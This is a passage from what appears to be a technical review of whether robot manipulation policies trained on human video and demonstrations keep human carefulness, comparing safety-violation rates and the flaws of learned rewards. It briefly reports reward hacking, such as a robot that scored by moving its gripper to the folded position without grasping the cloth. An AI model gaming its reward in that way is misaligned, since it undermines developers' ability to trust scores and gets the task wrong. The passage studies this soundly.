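Training the policy to predict image features or 3D motion as well as actions made the ordinary human video useful again. Image features helped most with new objects and scenes, and 3D motion helped most in familiar ones. Predicting pixels helped much less. But Li and colleagues say their robot still could not learn a new kind of movement from human video. It could apply a movement it already knew to new objects and places, but it could not, for example, learn to fold shorts after training on T-shirts. If a careful way of carrying something is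 a new movement for the robot, it may have the same difficulty learning it from video.

### Task knowledge that transferred

The strongest evidence is that human video helps a robot learn which object goes where, as in the egg-sorting task. RoboPCA shows that a robot can also learn from people's hands where to touch an object and how to turn its gripper.

Some evidence suggests that human video also helps a policy learn the order of steps. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer*, one part of the model chose the next step and another part carried it out. When only the second part had trained on human video, the first kept choosing "pick up the spice bottle" long after the robot had picked it up. Training both parts on the video worked better.

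Robots can also skip a step that people demonstrated. In the cup demonstrations that Doriwala and colleagues used, one arm passed the cup to the other, which placed it on the saucer. The trained robot sometimes skipped the handoff and placed the cup with the first arm. Since the instruction said only to place the cup on the saucer, the researchers reasonably did not score the handoff. But many careful actions, such as turning a mug's handle toward the person who will use it, are also unnecessary for completing an instruction, so a robot could leave them out without lowering its score.

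### Gentleness, clearance and tidiness

None of the five main comparisons (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer*, EgoScale, EgoStudy, EGOWAM and Scale's test) reports how hard the robot gripped, how fast it carried things or how much room it left around people. Their scores mostly count completed steps and correctly placed objects. In the egg task, the robot earned a point for each egg in the right carton and each carton it closed, but the scoring rule lists no penalty for cracked eggs. Doriwala and colleagues recorded whether the robot succeeded on its first attempt, which is closer to measuring skill than care.

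EgoScale comes closest to measuring tidiness. Its card task gave full marks for placing a card cleanly, 0.9 if the robot caused a minor disturbance and at most 0.7 if the disturbance was noticeable. The single-demonstration shirt task deducted 0.1 for a messy fold. But these deductions are part of the overall completion score, so a higher score does not necessarily mean tidier work. Zheng and colleagues also remark that human pretraining made a second robot's movements look smoother, but they did not measure smoothness.

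EgoScale measured how accurately its models predicted people's hand movements in new videos, and this accuracy correlated closely with the robot's completion scores. A model that predicts these movements well has probably learned something about when people slow down. The test does not show whether the robot slows down in the same places after fine-tuning on teleoperated demonstrations.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having a robot move a glass full of water and a dry one of the same weight, as Lastrico and colleagues did with people, using policies trained with and without human video. They could then compare the robot's speed, tilt and distance from nearby objects. Robots already track their joint positions, so measuring speed and tilt would need little new equipment.

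### Human habits that a gripper cannot copy

Some careful habits cannot transfer because the robot lacks the necessary body parts. Someone carrying a full bowl may steady it with a second hand, but RoboPCA used a robot with one arm. Its conversion also reduced the person's first hand to two fingers. A two-armed robot could copy the supporting hand if its arms could reach the right positions.

Copying a soft fingertip grip is harder. A person can spread the pressure on a thin plastic cup over several fingertips, but in EGOWAM a single number controls each gripper, so the policy cannot do the same. EgoScale's 22-joint hand can reproduce the fingers' positions much better, but its training videos contain no force measurements. Some researchers are trying to supply this missing information by recording touch along with video, as in *Ego2Real* (2026).

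The conversion also leaves out where people look. A person might glance toward a child before lifting a hot pan, but the glance never becomes an action for the robot to learn, because EgoScale and EGOWAM both correct for head movement and EGOWAM's robot has a fixed head camera. Filtering for a steady camera, as in *Ego Guidance*, may remove the clip altogether.

If a robot loses one of these habits, another can become unsafe to copy. Someone carrying a bowl with both hands can walk faster without spilling than someone using one hand. A one-armed robot that copied the two-handed carrier's pace would be less careful than that person.

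Developers can reduce such mismatches by asking people to move like the robot, as Li and colleagues did in the cup experiment. This made the video more useful for completing the task. But a person imitating a gripper handles a cup differently than usual, so the recording probably shows less of the care people normally take.

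## How safely cloned policies act compared with their demonstrations

A robot can knock over a glass and still complete its task, so success rate is a poor measure of safety. Applying the same safety rules to demonstrations and to the policies trained on them is a better test of whether cloning preserves the demonstrators' care. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) does this in two simulators that researchers often use to compare policies: LIBERO, which has tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa365, which has kitchen tasks, some with many steps.

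The rules cover eight kinds of hazard. For example, the robot should not strike objects, lose its grip on something it is carrying, let go of a plate halfway into a cabinet, or pick up ready-to-eat food after touching raw food. A program reads positions and contacts from the simulator 20 times per second and records each violation. The table shows how often the robot broke a rule in episodes where that rule applied.

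| Simulator | Human demonstrations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 (kitchen) | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO (tabletop) | 0.10% | 0.8% |

The policies broke rules eight or nine times as often as the people who demonstrated the tasks. The demonstrators' violations mostly involved contact. They clipped cabinets and other fixtures, set objects down hard, and sometimes picked up ready-to-eat food after touching raw food. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the program found in the demonstrations.

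The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policies because their episodes include failures, while the demonstrations are all successful. Depending on the policy, failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. On LIBERO, where most policies usually succeed, including failures probably explains only part of the gap. If one episode in ten failed and failures were seven times as risky as successes, leaving out the failures would divide the policies' violation rate by 1.6, and they would still break rules about five times as often as people. If half of the kitchen episodes failed, the same calculation would have policies breaking rules a little over twice as often as people.

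### More capable, but no safer per opportunity

Huang and colleagues also examined whether better training data makes a policy safer. They compared three versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 model. The first was trained on human demonstrations of 300 tasks and a large set of computer-generated demonstrations, the second only on demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, and the third on all of these. They tested all three in kitchens and with objects that were not in the training data.

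The success rate rose from 17.8% for the weakest version to 54.7% for the strongest. But violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, with differences within the margin of error. An opportunity is any moment when a rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. Even the strongest version broke at least one rule in 35.5% of its episodes.

The mix of violations changed. The more capable versions lost their grip less often, with violations per grasp falling from 0.044 to 0.025, but they more often failed to get food or liquid into the intended container, with that rate rising from 0.038 to 0.082. Collisions and unsafe starts to an action accounted for 88% of the opportunities for a violation, and their rates hardly changed. This pattern makes sense if cloning mainly improves what the task depends on, because a robot usually fails the task if it drops a bowl but not if it brushes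 against a cabinet.

### Reaching the goal unsafely

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, applied a different set of rules to 24 policies in the same two simulators. They defined eight families of constraints. Three limit contact force to 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object: one for the arm against furniture, one for a held object against furniture, and one for any contact. The others forbid the following:

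- moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimeters
- tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees
- letting a held object slip by 2 centimeters
- exceeding the torque limit of the arm's joints
- hitting the arm against itself

A rule applies only where the task allows the robot to obey it. For example, there is no tilt limit when the robot slides a bottle into a wine rack.

Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe, meaning that the robot broke a safety rule on the way to the goal. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its episodes but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Among the five kitchen policies that shared its test conditions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed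 between 45% and 48%.

These percentages look much worse than the 0.8% that Huang and colleagues reported for LIBERO, partly because one violation is enough to count a whole episode as unsafe. Counted that way, their LIBERO figures range from 3% to 27%, depending on the policy. The main results from Fan and colleagues include no human baseline, so we can't tell how many of these violations the demonstrators would have committed.

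Two of the tabletop policies were fine-tuned with RL. Their episodes were safe 76.4% and 78.2% of the time, within the range of 71.8% to 82.0% for the policies trained only on demonstrations. RL evidently did not make these two policies unusually safe or unsafe, but the results don't compare either policy with the same model before RL, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

Fan and colleagues also used the safety rules for training. They ran the VLA π0.5 on one set of LIBERO tasks 1,600 times and collected 607 pairs of successful episodes, each with one safe and one unsafe episode that began from the same situation. They then used direct preference optimization to train the policy to make the safe episode more likely relative to the unsafe one. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

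The policy could already act safely, since it had produced the safe episodes itself. A reward for success alone could not have trained it to favor safe behavior, because both episodes in every pair succeeded.

### Cloning only safe demonstrations

If demonstrators clip cabinets, a policy that copies them will probably do so too. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this source of violations by fine-tuning policies only on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking any rule. Their 200 simulated tasks include taking a cup from a crowded table without knocking anything over and closing a jar before lifting it.

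The 8,000 released demonstrations came from a motion planner, software that computes a path around obstacles. People marked 1,547 places to grasp the objects but did not choose how fast the robot moved or how far it stayed from obstacles. The experiment therefore tests whether cloning preserves safe behavior, but it can't establish that cloning preserves the way people behave.

Before fine-tuning, the policies broke no rules in 78% to 83% of episodes, but they looked this safe because they often never touched any of the task's objects. Peng and colleagues therefore also counted violations only among "engaged" episodes, in which the robot touched at least one such object. For π0.5, fine-tuning raised the share of engaged episodes from 41% to 84% and cut the share of engaged episodes with violations from 54% to 21%.

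Cloning safe demonstrations made this policy safer, but it still broke a rule in about a fifth of its engaged episodes. The other three fine-tuned policies did worse, with rates of up to 42%. Bad examples in the fine-tuning data cannot explain these violations, because the 40 demonstrations per task contained none.

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not reliably help. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task in two groups of tasks. When the robot had to retrieve an object from clutter, it never broke a rule, however many demonstrations it was trained on, and more demonstrations mainly helped it finish. When it had to put an object into a drawer without toppling anything, it almost never finished safely, and more demonstrations did not steadily improve its results. Peng and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need recordings of near-failures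 and recoveries.

### Adding the rule in words

Another option is to state the safety rule in the policy's instruction. Peng and colleagues trained three versions of each of three policies on the same demonstrations. The instruction left out the safety requirement in one version, stated it in plain English in another, and stated it as a logical formula in the third. The table shows the share of engaged episodes without a violation.

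| Task and policy | No safety clause | Plain English | Logical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

In the jar tasks, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, and the plain-English clause made all three policies safer by 11 to 13 percentage points. The same kind of clause made two policies less safe in the stack tasks, where the robot had to remove an object from a pile without toppling anything.

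One possible reason for the mixed results is that every demonstration obeyed the clause. The demonstrations included no cases in which adding or removing the clause changed what the demonstrator did, so they gave the policies little basis for linking the words to the movements. The jar rule also names a specific step, which may be easier to follow than an instruction not to topple things.

Huang and colleagues gave safety instructions at test time to a version of GR00T that had not been trained on them. A short prompt telling the robot to move slowly and put safety first cut the share of episodes with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%, but success fell from 43.9% to 26.4%. A long prompt that listed each hazard lowered the violation rate to 65.1% and the success rate to 6.9%. Violations probably fell mostly because the robot got less done.

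### Obstacles in the way

Demonstrations can show how to avoid an obstacle only if one is present. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VLSA* that objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely get in the robot arm's way. To create SafeLIBERO, they added everyday objects, such as a milk carton, to 16 of the tasks, either near the target or directly in the arm's path.

A version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO avoided collisions in only 17.1% of these simulated episodes, though it completed the task in 57.8%. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) later measured a similar rate, 23.1%, for π0.5 in *VLPSA*. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, the large teleoperation dataset, on a real arm matching the one used in that dataset, and it ran straight into the obstacles they had placed.

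The robot could usually have avoided these collisions. Hu and colleagues added a software filter that estimates the obstacle's position and changes the policy's commands only as much as needed to keep the gripper clear of it. Collision avoidance rose to 68.9%. Success rose to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked things over in front of its target. The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues protects the whole arm and any object it is holding, and it raised collision avoidance to 91.2%.

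In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in another simulator. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks, then added fixed or moving obstacles. The fine-tuned policy collided in 59% to 93% of episodes, depending on the task and the kind of obstacle. They then used RL to train a small second policy that uses π0.5's planned path as a guide and loses reward for collisions. This reduced the collision rate to between 8% and 34%. On a real robot, it also consistently reduced collisions with both fixed and moving obstacles, without further training on that robot.

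In these experiments, much of the caution comes from an added component that receives explicit information about obstacles. The component is useful for safety, but it means a deployed robot may steer around a laptop without having learned to do so from people.

### Hands and people

Some simulated tasks do include people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes one set of tasks in which the robot interacts with a simulated person, and another in which it has to move around a hand holding an object. Any safety violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. The table shows how often three policies succeeded, with the range across three difficulty levels.

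| Policy | Interacting with a person | Avoiding a hand |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83–89% | 51–59% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 73–85% | 50–55% |
| OpenVLA | 1–22% | 0–21% |

All three policies trained on the same 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, so safe data alone does not make a policy safe and capable. As in ManiGuard, a motion planner produced the movements. People specified only a few key gripper positions for each task and screened the results, so these demonstrations also show little about how a person would move near someone's hand.

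At the hardest level of hand avoidance, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%, so most of the failures were not collisions. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. Hesitating near a hand is safer than hitting it, but it may make a robot hard to work with.

In this test, the collision rate was 12.7% after training on 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% after training on 500. With about 150 episodes per setting, that is a difference of about four collisions, which could easily be chance. The motion planner, which had exact information about the scene, never collided.

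Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations that curved around obstacles on a table, then removed the obstacles. The robot moved directly to its target instead of repeating the curve, so the policy had apparently learned to take the detour because of the obstacles. They describe this test as exploratory and report no success rates for it, but it suggests that, with varied enough demonstrations, cloning can link a cautious movement to the hazard that calls for it.

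### Why cloned policies are less careful

Accumulating errors probably cause some of the violations. In RoboCasa365, Huang and colleagues found about 0.03 violations per opportunity in the shortest tasks and about 0.075 in the longest, as expected if the robot drifts further from familiar situations over time. However, longer tasks also involve harder steps, so drift may not be the only cause. Hu and colleagues saw a clearer case when their filter lifted the arm over an obstacle, leaving it higher than in most of the training data. The policy then sometimes behaved erratically and failed to return to the task.

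Recordings of people fixing a robot's mistakes could help with this problem. In *TRANSIC* (2024), people watched a real robot run a policy trained in simulation and took over when it was about to go wrong. A second policy learned from these corrections, and the robot then took safety-aware actions. This is evidence that human data can teach a robot more than how to complete tasks. People step in at risky moments, so their corrections contain more examples of care than ordinary demonstrations do. The finding does not show how the robot's violation rate compares with a person's.

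Drift also can't easily explain why a version of GR00T with three times the success rate was no safer per opportunity. A better explanation is that the training loss ignores consequences, so it doesn't give errors more weight where precision prevents harm. Fan and colleagues suggest something similar, that the policies learn to match actions or endpoints rather than to limit force, tilt or disturbance to nearby objects. This explanation fits their finding that preference training improved safety once the labels distinguished safe successes from unsafe ones. Repeating that training with shuffled safety labels would show how much of the gain came from the labels rather than the extra practice.

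A policy that relies on cameras may be unable to sense the forces involved in some violations. The excessive forces that Fan and colleagues recorded on LIBERO typically lasted just one control step, which leaves no time to react, so a robot would have to prevent them by approaching more gently. But missing force data can't explain why robots pushed objects aside or tilted what they were carrying. Both are usually visible on camera, and these violations typically lasted for dozens of steps.

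In other cases, the task may force the robot to break the rule. On 26 of the 58 tasks Fan and colleagues analyzed, even the safest policy had some unsafe successes. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode by every policy broke a rule. A person might have to touch the drawer just as hard, in which case the rule is too strict for that task. Such a rule can inflate the policies' violation rates, but it can't explain the gap Huang and colleagues found, because they judged people and policies by the same rules on the same benchmarks.

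The thresholds matter too. A limit of 5 millimeters counts a harmless nudge as a violation, and simulators do not reproduce brief impacts accurately. When Fan and colleagues made moderate changes to their thresholds, the ranking of policies stayed largely the same, but the percentages still depend on the thresholds chosen. The comparison with demonstrators is more reliable, since a threshold that is too strict affects both the policies and the demonstrators. Huang and colleagues could also vary six of the seven thresholds they tested without changing the verdict on any demonstration.

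Violation rates in simulation are a poor guide to how often a real robot will break the same rules. Peng and colleagues ran three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 episodes in each of 12 conditions. Success rates in simulation correlated closely with those on the real robot (0.91), but violation rates barely correlated (0.09). The real robot did have the same kinds of accident, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer. In a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues also found that 4 of 26 successful episodes broke a rule.

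## Rewards learned from human video and what they score

Developers can use videos of people to build a reward for later RL instead of copying the people's movements. Such a reward preserves the care people take only if careful behavior scores higher than careless behavior.

A cup of coffee can come down gently on a table over 8 seconds, or follow the same path in 4 seconds and hit the table hard. Nothing spills in either case, and the final images look identical. At 10 frames per second, the gentle version takes 80 steps and the hard one takes 40.

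In an early method, *Reinforcement Learning with Videos*, Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) gave the last step of each human video a large reward and every other step the same small one, so the reward did not depend on how the person did the task. They acknowledged that this implicitly assumes the observed behavior is good.

### Distance to a goal image

VIP, a method from 2022, uses a neural network $\phi$ that turns an image into a list of numbers. Training on egocentric video teaches the network to place images far apart if many frames separate them. The user supplies an image $g$ of the finished task, and each step earns the amount by which it shortens the distance to that image:

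$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image at step $t$. A successor called LIV also accepts a goal described in words.

Adding up the rewards from each step cancels the intermediate distances, leaving the starting distance minus the final one. The gentle placement and the slam therefore get the same total reward. The slam would score lower only if it left a visible trace, such as a ring of coffee.

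Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, criticize methods that measure value by the time remaining until the goal. If a person waits 3 seconds for a child to move away before putting a cup down, every earlier image counts as 30 frames further from the goal, so the considerate pause lowers the value of everything before it. They also point out that human videos show mostly successes, so a reward learned from them can give a high score to a robot that looks right but achieves nothing.

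### Progress and elapsed time

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, do without the goal image. They train a model to look at two frames, $u$ and $v$, from an expert video of $T$ frames and predict the share of the video that separates them:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The distance is negative if the frames are in reverse order, which teaches the model to recognize backward movement. During RL, the reward at each step is the predicted distance between two successive frames, with a bonus for success.

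The table shows what the reward for the cup would be if the model had learned from people who took 8 seconds and its predictions were exact. The calculation uses a bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, so later rewards are worth less.

| | Gentle, 8 seconds | Slam, 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80 | 40 |
| Reward per step | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Total without discounting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total with discounting | 0.69 | 0.83 |
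| Total with discounting and bonus | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The slam passes through the same images in half as many steps, so the reward per step is twice as large. The two total rewards are equal without discounting, but with discounting and the bonus, the slam's total is about 30% higher.

Careful demonstrations can even increase the reward for rushing. If people spend half their time lowering the cup through the last 5 centimeters, those centimeters account for half of the progress reward. A robot that drops the cup through them in a single step collects that half at once.

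Liu and colleagues intend stalls and backward movements to earn little reward or be penalized, which helps when a robot is stuck. But this could also give a robot a low score for stopping to let someone reach across the table, or for lifting a cup back out of that person's way.

The method works well for teaching tasks. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using 100 videos of each task made by scripted programs. It beat the other learned rewards on nine tasks, and it also beat the simulator's hand-designed reward on nine. On three tasks, combining 20 videos of people with a single simulated video worked much better than either source alone, so the human videos contributed information about the tasks. The tests measured task success but not how the robot handled objects.

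*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removes duration even more explicitly. It takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labels them from 0 to 1, so a 4-second video and an 8-second one get the same labels. One version of its reward adds the current progress score at every step. If an episode always lasted 80 steps, the gentle placement would score about 40 points and the slam about 60, because after the slam the cup would stay at full progress for the second half of the episode.

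### Agreement with predicted motion

Verghese and Atkeson's own method scores how objects move. They collect egocentric videos of people doing a task, track points on the relevant objects, and train a model to predict where each point will go next. The robot then earns a reward for moving the points in the predicted directions:

$$r_t = \sum_{\text{points}} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}} \cdot \Delta p^{\text{obs}}}{\lVert \Delta p^{\text{pred}}\rVert\,\lVert \Delta p^{\text{obs}}\rVert},\, 0\right)$$

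The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and observed movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they are opposed. The formula replaces negative values with 0.

This reward can depend partly on how the robot does a task. If people keep cups level, the model should predict that the rim and base move down together, and a robot that tips the cup will get a lower reward because the rim swings sideways.

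Speed affects the total reward only as a side effect of the number of steps. The formula divides by the lengths of the movements, which removes how far the cup traveled in each step, so a fast step and a slow one in the same direction both earn 1 per point. Without discounting, the gentle placement would earn 80 per point instead of 40 because it has twice as many steps. But this rewards slowness anywhere, not just where it prevents harm, so a robot that moved slowly for 79 steps and slammed the cup down in the last one would also earn 80.

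To test the method on a real arm, Verghese and Atkeson cloned a policy from 10 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. They then used RL to learn corrections to it over 100 practice episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with 20 trials per run.

| Task | Cloned policy | After RL with VIP | After RL with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
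| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Training with VIP made the robot worse at every task. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip grasping the cloth and move its gripper straight to where it would be after the fold. VIP also gave some reward to an attempt in which the robot missed the microwave handle and pulled back anyway. The motion reward gave that attempt no reward because the microwave had not moved.

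The comparison somewhat favors the motion reward because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task, while VIP is a general model. The results support their criticism of VIP but don't show that the motion reward made the robot gentler.

### Probability under a video model

A fourth approach asks how closely the robot's behavior resembles past video. Developers train a model to predict the next frame, then reward the robot when its own frames are easy to predict. VIPER, from 2023, uses the log-probability of each new frame:

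$$r_t = \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), Diffusion Reward (2024) instead uses the negative of the model's uncertainty about what comes next. The score is therefore high when recent frames look familiar enough for the model to predict confidently.

Only video-prediction rewards directly score whether a robot moves in a humanlike manner. Other rewards first reduce the video to a summary, such as the distance to a goal or the direction an object moved, so the manner of movement matters only if it changes that summary. A video model has to predict everything visible, including a cup's speed, tilt and distance from a laptop. If people in the training videos set cups down gently 95% of the time, the first frames that reveal a slam lower the log-likelihood by about 3.0 nats, compared with about 0.05 for frames that reveal a gentle placement.

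Even so, the gentle placement may score lower than the slam because it lasts longer. If ordinary details such as flickering light subtract another 0.1 nats per frame, the gentle placement scores about −8.05 in total and the slam about −7.0. Averaging over the frames of the movement would put the gentle placement ahead again, at −0.10 against −0.17.

The same formula penalizes things that are unusual but harmless. A mug with an unusual pattern that had a probability of one in a thousand would receive a penalty of 6.9 nats, more than twice the penalty for slamming. Because the model measures only how common something is, it would also reward slamming if most people in the videos slammed their cups. If those videos contained only human hands, it would penalize the appearance of the robot's own arm.

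*A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, reports that VIPER performed well on simulated control tasks, Atari games and a simulated robot benchmark. These tests measure task learning, so they don't establish that the reward transfers human gentleness. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking as a problem with such methods, meaning that a policy can score highly through behavior its designers did not want. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines, again trained on expert videos of simulated tasks.

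Some later methods rely less on overall familiarity. GenReward, introduced in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines similarity to a generated video with progress toward a goal frame. *Dream2Reward* predicts the change that a successful attempt would produce and compares it with the change the robot actually produces. This should reduce the penalty for irrelevant novelty, but the reward may also lose details of how a task is done that don't affect success.

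### Vision-language models as judges

Developers can also show a video to a vision-language model and ask how well the robot did. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such judges to give a score from 1 to 5:

$$r = f(\text{video}, \text{instruction}) \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

A 5 means the final state meets every requirement of the task, and a 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed. Both versions of the cup task should get a 5.

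Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created some from successful recordings. They paired a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or cut the video short so the task looked unfinished. They gave a score of 5 to every original demonstration in their sample of Open X-Embodiment, including any in which the operator was rough. They also used robot attempts that people had scored for progress.

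Their benchmark has 2,831 episodes with human-checked labels. The larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 points, the best result among the 22 models they tested. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's reward model has since reduced the error to 0.40, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra.

Lee and colleagues also used their larger judge for RL on a real robot arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials after training with different sources of reward.

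| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RL) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The trained judge provided much of the benefit of a human judge. Like the trained judge, the human rewarded only success, giving 1 point if the robot finished the task and 0 otherwise. A trained judge that matched the human would therefore make the robot better at finishing the task, but not necessarily more careful.

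A judge's score can also depend on how the instruction is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,390 robot recordings with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. In one example, a judge gave the same recording a 1 when the instruction began "Pick radish, then" and a 5 when it began "After picking radish".

The table shows how often a judge gave the same recording a failing score (1 or 2) under one paraphrase and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The last column covers paraphrases that switch between describing an action and describing its result.

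| Judge | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

These general-purpose models are older than today's best, but neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. Specialized training helped when Jeung and colleagues penalized a small model for scoring paraphrases differently, which cut its contradictions in the hardest category from 20% to 6%.

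In another test, judges picked the best of 20 recordings. Judges that contradicted themselves less often generally picked better recordings, so these contradictions probably affect training as well.

The benchmark's filter discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, including by adding or dropping a word such as "slowly". This was correct for its purpose, but it means the benchmark does not test whether judges respond to such words. If a developer asks for the cup to be set down slowly, a judge trained to score the final state might still give a 5 to a robot that slams it down.

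### Rewards that count harm

Some newer scoring systems account for harm, based on explicit labels or measurements rather than on how people usually behave.

In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) labeled 2,301 real robot episodes for collisions, spills, damage and contact with people. GPT-6.1 Sol made the first labels, and people reviewed about half of the episodes. A completed task starts at 5 points and loses 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, which includes the robot hitting a person. It can lose up to 1 more point for retries.

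Slamming the cup onto the table would score 4.5 if it spilled a little coffee and 3 if it emptied the cup. Without a spill, it might still score 5, because the rules define a collision as hitting something other than the target, and the table is the target.

Navasardyan and colleagues also checked whether existing reward models' scores reflect differences in quality. A reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks. Among successful attempts, the rankings from RoboReward 8B and another model, Robometer, correlated only weakly with the reviewer's (0.22 for each), while those from the group's own score reached 0.50. The sample is small, but the result is to be expected from models trained mainly on completion and progress.

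General-purpose models also miss most severe harm. The best judge tested, Claude Opus 5.5, recognized over 93% of harmless clips but only 34% of those showing severe harm. A robot trained on its scores would often receive no penalty for the worst accidents.

Leng and colleagues' model can label every half second of a video as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Failures include major task errors and unsafe or destructive events. In a 40-episode test, the model caught 53% of failure steps but also labeled about 11% of normal steps as failures. No general-purpose model caught more than 12% of failure steps. "Suboptimal" includes hesitant movement, so the gentle placement could lose points if it looked hesitant.

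*Eval-Actions* (2026) has a similar tension. Its experts scored recordings for smoothness and visible collisions, but also for efficiency.

In simulation, developers can measure contact directly. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, used such measurements to train a reward model with a safety score $S$ between 0 and 1:

$$v = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

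$P$ measures progress, $G$ whether the robot pursued the right goal, $M$ the quality of handling and $E$ stability. The safety score, $S$, falls with abnormal contact, excessive actions and abrupt changes. A slam with a safety score of 0.3 and perfect scores otherwise would get 0.545 from the formula. A further rule caps the value at 0.339 whenever safety is low, so the slam would score about a third as much as a perfect gentle placement.

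Kong and colleagues used the model and a check for overrated attempts to choose recordings for behavior cloning. On videos of real robots, the robot completed the task cleanly in 42 of 60 chosen recordings, up from 35 of 60. This is modest but direct evidence that a learned reward can favor cleaner work when its labels measure how cleanly the task was done.

Scoring force usually requires sensors or a hand-written penalty. *TaRL* (2026) learns rewards from touch, which cameras miss, but trains them to predict task progress, so they don't necessarily favor gentle contact. *ContactRL* (2025) studied a robot that deliberately makes contact with people. When the reward covered only reaching the target, contact force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding a hand-written force term cut this to 13%, and adding terms for jerkiness and proximity cut it to 0.2%.

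Researchers often combine learned and hand-written rewards. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) adds a force penalty to a reward learned from preferences. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) teaches a robot from videos of people but sets the collision penalties by hand. The robot loses 3.0 points for hitting the ground or itself and 1.5 for hitting other objects.

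Researchers assess discomfort by asking the person affected or measuring their reactions. *PrioriTouch* (2025) uses a person's feedback during tasks such as bed bathing to learn how much force they will accept on each part of the body. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals that occur when people notice an error. A simulated arm learned a task among obstacles better with these signals, recorded from 12 people, than with only a reward for success.

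### What "preference" means here

In ordinary usage, a preference involves alternatives. Someone who sees both versions of the cup task and picks the gentle one has expressed a preference.

Researchers who learn rewards from video often use "preference" more loosely, without requiring anyone to have compared two ways of doing the task. Verghese and Atkeson say their model captures the demonstrator's preferences, by which they mean how objects tend to move at each step. *A Survey* describes predictable behavior as matching "implicit preferences" in the training data. Wu and colleagues train one of their models as a preference judge, but the "preferred" frame is the later one.

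People's behavior is evidence of what they want, although many different rewards can explain the same behavior. People may also want robots to behave differently from people. For example, a person could be happy to hand a friend a knife at close range but want a robot to stay further away. Videos of friends handing each other knives would not reveal this preference, no matter how many were collected.

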